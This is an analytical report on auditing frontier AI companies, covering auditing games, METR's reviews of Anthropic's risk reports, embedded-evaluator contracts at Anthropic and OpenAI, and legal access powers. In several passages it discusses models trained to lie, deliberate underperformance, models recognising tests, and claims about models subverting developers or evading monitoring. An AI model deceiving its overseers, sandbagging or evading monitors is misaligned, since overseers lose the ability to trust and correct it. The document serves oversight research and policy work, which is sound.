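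| White-box, reading activations | The reported answers are the model's own; it is not knowingly lying | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 for substituted answers (Goyal and colleagues); lie detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65 on trained liars (Cooney and colleagues) | What the model believes, with any confidence |
| White-box, retraining | The model cannot score higher than reported | One worked example restored full performance (Taylor and colleagues) | Whether a low score was deliberate |
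| Training data | Nobody trained the model to favor a particular person | Screening flagged planted examples that black-box audits gave no hint of (Lamerton and Roger) | Data the developer does not hand over |
| Records and staff | The company tested before internal use and followed its policy; no other model exists | None of these experiments tested this | Whether the records are complete |

The last row is based only on argument. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff partly because interviews can cover subjects that a company has not documented well, but nobody in these studies tested whether auditors could find a broken promise planted in a company.

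The games also leave out the problem of undisclosed models, because the organizers handed the auditors every model they were supposed to judge.

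## Reviews of one developer's risk reports with less and with more access

None of the experiments with planted flaws covered a company's records or staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, with varying access. These reviews are the closest thing to a comparison between reading a developer's documents and inspecting the developer.

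Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, covering all its models. The February report rates four dangers: sabotage by a model, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research.

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Result |
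|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus further answers in writing and in conversation | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR found this justified on balance | METR agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Anthropic left five passages out of the public report | METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak |
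| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report, a private supplement and correspondence | Anthropic could redact or veto the review and did neither | METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | The internal report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review and did neither | METR kept its conclusions after Anthropic commented |
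| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 report | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence from METR's accompanying assessment | METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

METR's summaries of the first two reviews do not mention whether Anthropic could have blocked them.

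### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Sabotage here means a model with access to an organization's systems tampering with those systems, or with the organization's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that this risk was low for Opus 4 and 4.1. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" reasoning toward bad goals that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely.

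Because METR had both versions of the report, it could determine whether the redactions were reasonable, which public readers cannot do. It found that they were, and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR also acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

In March 2026 METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 with more reservations. It was concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests, and it noted some minor misbehavior that those tests had not caught, so they may have missed other cases too. METR said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident. It also had its own measurements of the model's abilities and results from some unpublished tests (METR, 2026).

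### A survey of 16 employees

In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". The concern is that a model able to do research by itself could speed up a technical field, particularly AI, so much that it upsets the balance of power or produces new dangers. Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer measure this ability in Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

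In May, METR judged the evidence inadequate. It could make its most important objection from the report's text alone. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research. Progress could still become much faster if models ran all the experiments and people merely chose the direction. The reviewers also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would show the danger earlier than fields such as biology.

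They also considered the sample small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same answer, up to about 17 percent of the staff could still disagree, based on a standard 95 percent bound.

A careful reader could also have found that Anthropic is more confident in the report's summary than in the argument supporting it. In the summary, Anthropic describes the model as "far from" being able to fully automate the necessary work. In the section METR reviewed, it writes only that the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point.

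Other objections depended on the survey questions, which Anthropic shared with METR privately. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49 percent and one who put it at 0.1 percent would have chosen the same answer. The heading above the crucial question also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which METR thought could push employees toward lower estimates. METR recommended more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 percent.

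In the private material, examples of the model's mistakes and data on its use inside Anthropic made METR think the risk was lower, but they were still insufficient. METR wrote that, with only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

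So in both March and May, experience from public use made up for weaknesses in Anthropic's documents. Nobody has such experience with a model that only the company's employees use. By May Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report's argument nor METR's verdict covered.

### The miscounted answer

Anthropic's claim that none of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold was slightly wrong. Five had first given an answer higher than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up.

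Readers could not see the miscount in the public text, although Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers in the system card for Opus 4.6. The card explained that these employees had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. A program that looks for contradictions could have paired "none" in the report with "five" in the card, but the explanation would have seemed to resolve the conflict. A reader could at most have asked Anthropic for each person's final answer. METR learned of the miscount from Anthropic in correspondence.

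Correcting the count barely changes the result. The five initial answers matter more, since they made up almost a third of the sample and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question and given an answer that implied less risk than they believed, the follow-up would not have caught it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

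METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review in late April. It left the miscount out of the second because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

### A review of the internal report alone

METR had less information to work with in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". METR began this work before Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

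This is the clearest case of document-only review in the series, although the reviewers read a fuller text than the public could. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment takes up more than 60 pages and includes a review of its argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Careful readers can test the logic of such an argument, but these reviewers had no correspondence through which they could have discovered any error like the miscounted answer.

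### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

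METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speedup of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by writing "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

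The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out the uncertainty. If the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 44 percent. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that figure, but it would still be far from negligible. The public text gave readers a reason to think the company had not passed the threshold, when the private text suggested that it might have.

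A very suspicious reader could have got close to the truth, because by Grossman's reasoning about sellers, anyone who states only that a number is below 2 probably has a number just below 2. But most people do not read that way. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim to investors without questioning it, reporting that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

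METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. The reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could see the difference in wording because it had two versions of the same document. Finding it required no interviews or model access, and text-comparison software could have flagged it. A regulator could learn a good deal just by obtaining the private version of each risk report. California's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries, so it might get the public wording or something shorter.

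### Eleven weeks inside

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

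Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for this work. That fits METR's own list of what Anthropic offered, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: metrics, benchmark scores, analyses, forecasts and interviews. METR did test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, but METR's *Updates* lists that as a separate evaluation.

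METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
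| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, one year now brings almost as much progress as two years did before. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models and statistical assumptions. The wider range came from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

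Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Access to internal data affected the estimate in two ways. First, it let METR include unreleased models. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone left room to argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, but the internal scores ruled this out. Those scores raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty, and were useful mainly as evidence that the faster pace had lasted.

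Internal data also helped METR explain the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which outsiders could hardly establish without the company's records. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. If that guess is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7. Anthropic's public sentence, which was about the speedup due to AI, could then have been literally true even in October.

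The interviews did not settle what caused the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if that estimate is right, research as a whole may speed up by less, because researchers may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

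### What METR's readers must take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

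METR's contract let it disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They can examine the benchmark analysis, which by itself supports anything from slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, but not much of what persuaded METR that the acceleration was probably about twofold.

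The gaps matter particularly for predictions. Mowshowitz infers from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full version.

Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's reviews in May and October 2026, when METR had less access. The review with the most access therefore produced the findings that outsiders can check least. This is understandable, because the details about training that would help a reader judge the rate of progress would also help a competitor. But it means the public has to read METR's assessment much as it reads a developer's system card, knowing less than the writer does.

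METR has better reasons to be accurate than Anthropic does. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. According to METR, donors had pledged about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so the free use probably doesn't influence it much. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it publicly criticized the wording of Anthropic's report.

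But METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work again, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict checked that person's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation is not evidence of what the check would have found, but it shows that Anthropic decided what METR could examine.

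Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He also conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish has seen the evidence, so his agreement gives some support to the conclusions. It would give more if the findings clearly hurt the company, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster.

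Even with the redactions, METR's text was useful to people who had nothing else. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, compared the public version with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for acceleration. At the time, Anthropic had said only, in the filing for its share sale, that it might "imminently" do so. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

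### How far the reviews can be compared

Comparing these reviews cannot isolate the effect of access, because METR did not design them as an experiment and they covered different models, dates and subjects. The reviews of May and November 2026 come closest to a fair comparison, because both dealt with automated research and METR had far more access the second time. But Anthropic's models also became much more capable in those six months. METR might have raised the same doubt about the threshold with the access it had in May, provided it had seen the private report.

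The reviews also lack the known right answers that make auditing games informative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, regardless of how much access it had. Anthropic may have been right each time, or both organizations may have missed the same problem, which more reviews of the same kind might never reveal.

All five reviews concern one developer, which invited the scrutiny and let METR publish unwelcome findings. A company with more to hide might not have mentioned the missing survey answer or handed over a private report that differed from the public one. But access to systems has also produced findings at OpenAI, where METR's 2026 review found that some internal training runs were unmonitored when testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

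METR could make its next review of a risk report a better test of what access adds, with little extra effort. One group of reviewers could read only the public version and write down its verdict and doubts. A second could do the same with the private version, and a third with records and interviews. Comparing the three groups' findings would show what each kind of access added for the same models on the same date. METR would have to keep the groups from talking to one another until they had finished, and Anthropic would have to let METR publish all three sets of findings.

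## The terms on which outside evaluators enter AI companies

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed to it. Almost every assessment of a frontier developer that relies on more than published text and released models also requires the developer's agreement. A contract determines what the evaluator can see and how much of it the public will learn. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that outsiders rarely see the terms of these contracts. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements whose main clauses are public, so readers can now compare them.

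The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators access to AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and evaluators who test only the model do not see how the company monitors it or what procedures it follows.

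### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with the access that the best current assessments have | Much of the information, because the company supplies it |
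| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Some of the company's statements |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | That the company is not carrying out a well-prepared deception |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with evidence that can rule out significant deception | Very little |

An auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter only at the top level, and at each lower level has to assume, to some degree, that there is none.

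Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judge the top two levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible and call for research funding and early trials. Part of the difficulty is probably that ruling out deception requires evidence the company could not have altered. Cryptographic proofs and sealed chips might eventually provide such evidence for test scores, but they cannot show that meeting minutes are complete.

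They also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once any of them stopped being true, for example because the company had updated the model.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make a narrower proposal in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, that an outside reviewer assess whether a company follows its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage a company's reputation.

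In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, such a reviewer could have checked how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, but would still have had to choose between two interpretations of the framework. A company can also pass a compliance review if its framework requires very little.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic's summary, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording does not specify how much the evaluators may see or publish, so the pledge's value depends on the contracts.

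Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, a place to work and about the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. It withholds some kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It can share details of the architecture when they are important to an assessment.

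Anthropic cannot block publication. It can require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may publicly state whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had.

This redaction right is narrower than the one that applied to METR's acceleration assessment, published in November. METR disclosed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that assessment. The practical difference will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories. Readers will get their first indication when METR publishes something under the new terms and comments on what is missing.

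Anthropic has three tiers for outside evaluators. In the lowest, Anthropic chooses the information for a narrow investigation, and the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, worked on terms close to the lowest tier when it reviewed the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review. Unlike readers of a published report, SecureBio could press for details, but all the answers came from Anthropic.

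### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI has agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training).

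Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Both agreements differ from Anthropic's agreement with METR on nearly every point.

| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI approves beforehand |
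| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use, with listed exceptions | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documentation |
| Limits on publication | No veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about internal-only models |
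| Redaction | Categories defined in advance, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | None, though METR gets free use of models | Apollo generally asks for market rates | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |

The entry on Apollo's payment reflects its general policy of not accepting fees that depend on the outcome of its work (Apollo Research, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025).

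Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish any results about that model. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they may influence the company. The public will learn nothing from them about internal models, which it knows the least about.

The restriction on staff conversations could also matter a great deal, because Apollo may have no other source for things employees know but nobody wrote down. OpenAI could then keep a finding out of Apollo's report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, so they would at least know something was missing.

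Transluce must ask OpenAI for any additional access it wants during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

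METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehavior during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

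OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce's description of its own access supports his argument. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, Anthropic's agreement with METR seems to move toward AAL-2, while the narrower OpenAI pilots look closer to AAL-1.

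### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo planned to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not encourage them to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give it away if they did.

In early December, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI took the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued.

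Apollo said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, later sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less than it had announced, and too little to assess the four claims.

Meinke and Chen may be describing the same facts. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints for a first stage, which could mean very few. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more could follow. But if the access stays as narrow as Meinke describes, Apollo could address little beyond the first claim, and could address that claim only for part of one model's training. To test the third claim, Apollo would need records of how models behaved while OpenAI's staff were using them.

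Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from OpenAI's announcement, which lists many kinds of evidence but not how much of each Apollo would get. The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo spoke up, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

### Access that a company cannot refuse

All of these agreements are voluntary. In the European Union, however, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission, acting through its AI Office, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the documents it has demanded are not enough to establish whether the provider complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. It may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks the same fines as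 one that supplies misleading information.

Article 92 provides for cases where documents are inadequate, but it covers access to models and does not mention interviews with staff. The act's duties also generally apply to models on the European market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could use this power to inspect a model that a company uses only internally.

The Commission may appoint experts to do the work, which could be important because the AI Office has few staff. The experts must be independent of AI providers. METR already gives the office technical assistance, but the independence requirement could make it harder to appoint an organization that also has a team inside Anthropic.

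Signatories of the European code of practice also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions, including when a company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the legal regime as well as the voluntary one.

Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law provides for routine inspections, and California's Attorney General needs an investigation before he can subpoena records.

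A federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, to hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The deployment ban would probably be the stronger incentive for the largest companies.

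Other proposals would make access a condition of something companies want. Brundage and colleagues suggest building audits into government purchasing rules, with stricter requirements in areas such as defense and health. They also want a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to the body's standards.

Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can host outside organizations instead. The dispute with Apollo weakens that argument because it shows that a company can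 control an assessment's scope even after announcing the assessment.

### Evaluators who depend on their hosts

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A bank cannot expel its examiners, who work for the government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic also has thousands of employees, while METR told the press that it had about 35.

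Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. It accepts free use of models, which has commercial value. It also received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, had funded that program. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected Coefficient's money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

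The argument about the grant is speculative, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence and wording. The threat of losing access is harder to dismiss. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt on close calls, even if everyone involved is honest. Readers could not detect this from the published findings, which would show only the final judgment.

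Conflict-of-interest rules solve part of the problem. METR commits to disclosing conflicts it cannot remove. Apollo accepts payment for its evaluations but takes no grants or investments from the organizations it evaluates, and it bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Neither rule reduces the harm to an evaluator of losing a company's goodwill. To reduce that harm, the evaluator would need a right of access that the company cannot withdraw, or enough other work to keep operating if the company expelled it.

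Funding remains a problem even when a company recognizes it. Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's fees may matter little to a firm of Accenture's size, but they could matter a lot to the team that does the work. Anthropic argues that a pooled fund or the government should pay in the long run, but neither source exists yet.

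Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The contributors to their paper include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine the recommendations closely, although several would restrict the contributors' own organizations.

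### The risk to secrets

Access also creates a way for secrets to leak. Anthropic says it withholds architecture details because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak would be damaging, and the information is seldom relevant to risk.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

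An embedded team can reduce this danger because it works on the developer's computers and does not need to take the evidence away. Anthropic's agreement also separates the six METR employees from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. In its work generally, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it.

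This separation prevents team members from asking most of their colleagues to check their reasoning about confidential evidence. It is still a reasonable condition of access, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The case for secrecy also depends on the type of evidence. Details of training methods could help a competitor, but the date a manager approved a release seldom would. Some skepticism is warranted when a company gives the same reason for withholding both.

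### Claims that may be too loose to audit

Even an independent evaluator with full access needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned to do well on such tests.

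Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for creative ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying data as they could. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but could form their own view on difficult scientific judgments. Publication would also let companies learn from one another, which they find socially and legally difficult to do in private, and would expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

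Apollo Research favors making the claims more precise. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer can continue safely only if it can confidently make the four claims in the OpenAI pilot.

The claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use is a good test of this approach. A single clear attempt in the logs would refute it. Finding no attempt would support it only if the company's monitoring would have detected one. That depends on the fourth claim, which researchers cannot yet reliably establish. So precise claims let an evaluator catch some failures, but Cotra is right that they do not make up for the missing science.

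Her objection applies less to claims about what a company did. An auditor doesn't need a theory of how models deceive to find out whether the company ran a test before employees began using a model, or who approved a release. Compliance reviews could start now with claims like these.

The contracts also restrict the alternative Cotra prefers. OpenAI can redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. Even in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where openness was a central aim, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

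### A language model inside the company

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting AI analyze or summarize records that are too sensitive to show even to an embedded evaluator. An auditor could write a list of questions, and the company could run a language model over the records on its own computers and share only the answers.

One question might be when employees first used each model and when the company finished testing it for dangerous capabilities. The answer could be a table of dates, with no code or training secrets. The language model would do the same work as a program that reads published documents, but with much better source material.

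| Limit of public text | What internal records would change |
|---|---|
| Missing test conditions and numbers of attempts | Logs could supply both for every recorded run |
| No dates for internal use, testing or approval | System records could supply most of them |
| Only favorable results may appear | The program could compare the published result with all the results in the records |
| An unreleased model may go unmentioned | Records of training, computing and internal use could reveal it |
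| Some events were never recorded | Nothing |
| The company chooses what to hand over | Little, unless the auditor has another source |
| A test may be badly designed, or a model may recognize it | Little, though transcripts may contain clues |

If the records are complete, reviewing them would provide strong evidence of whether the company reported its results accurately and followed its policy. But it is hard to know whether they are complete. If a company has 10,000 test records and hands over 9,500, a program could read all 9,500 without finding any sign of the other 500.

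An auditor with a second source could do better. If logs of computing use identify the test runs, the auditor could pick 50 runs at random and check whether each has a record. If 5 percent of the records were missing, the chance of finding all 50 would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so the auditor would very probably notice the gap. If the company had removed only one especially damaging record, the auditor would miss it 99.5 percent of the time with a sample of 50.

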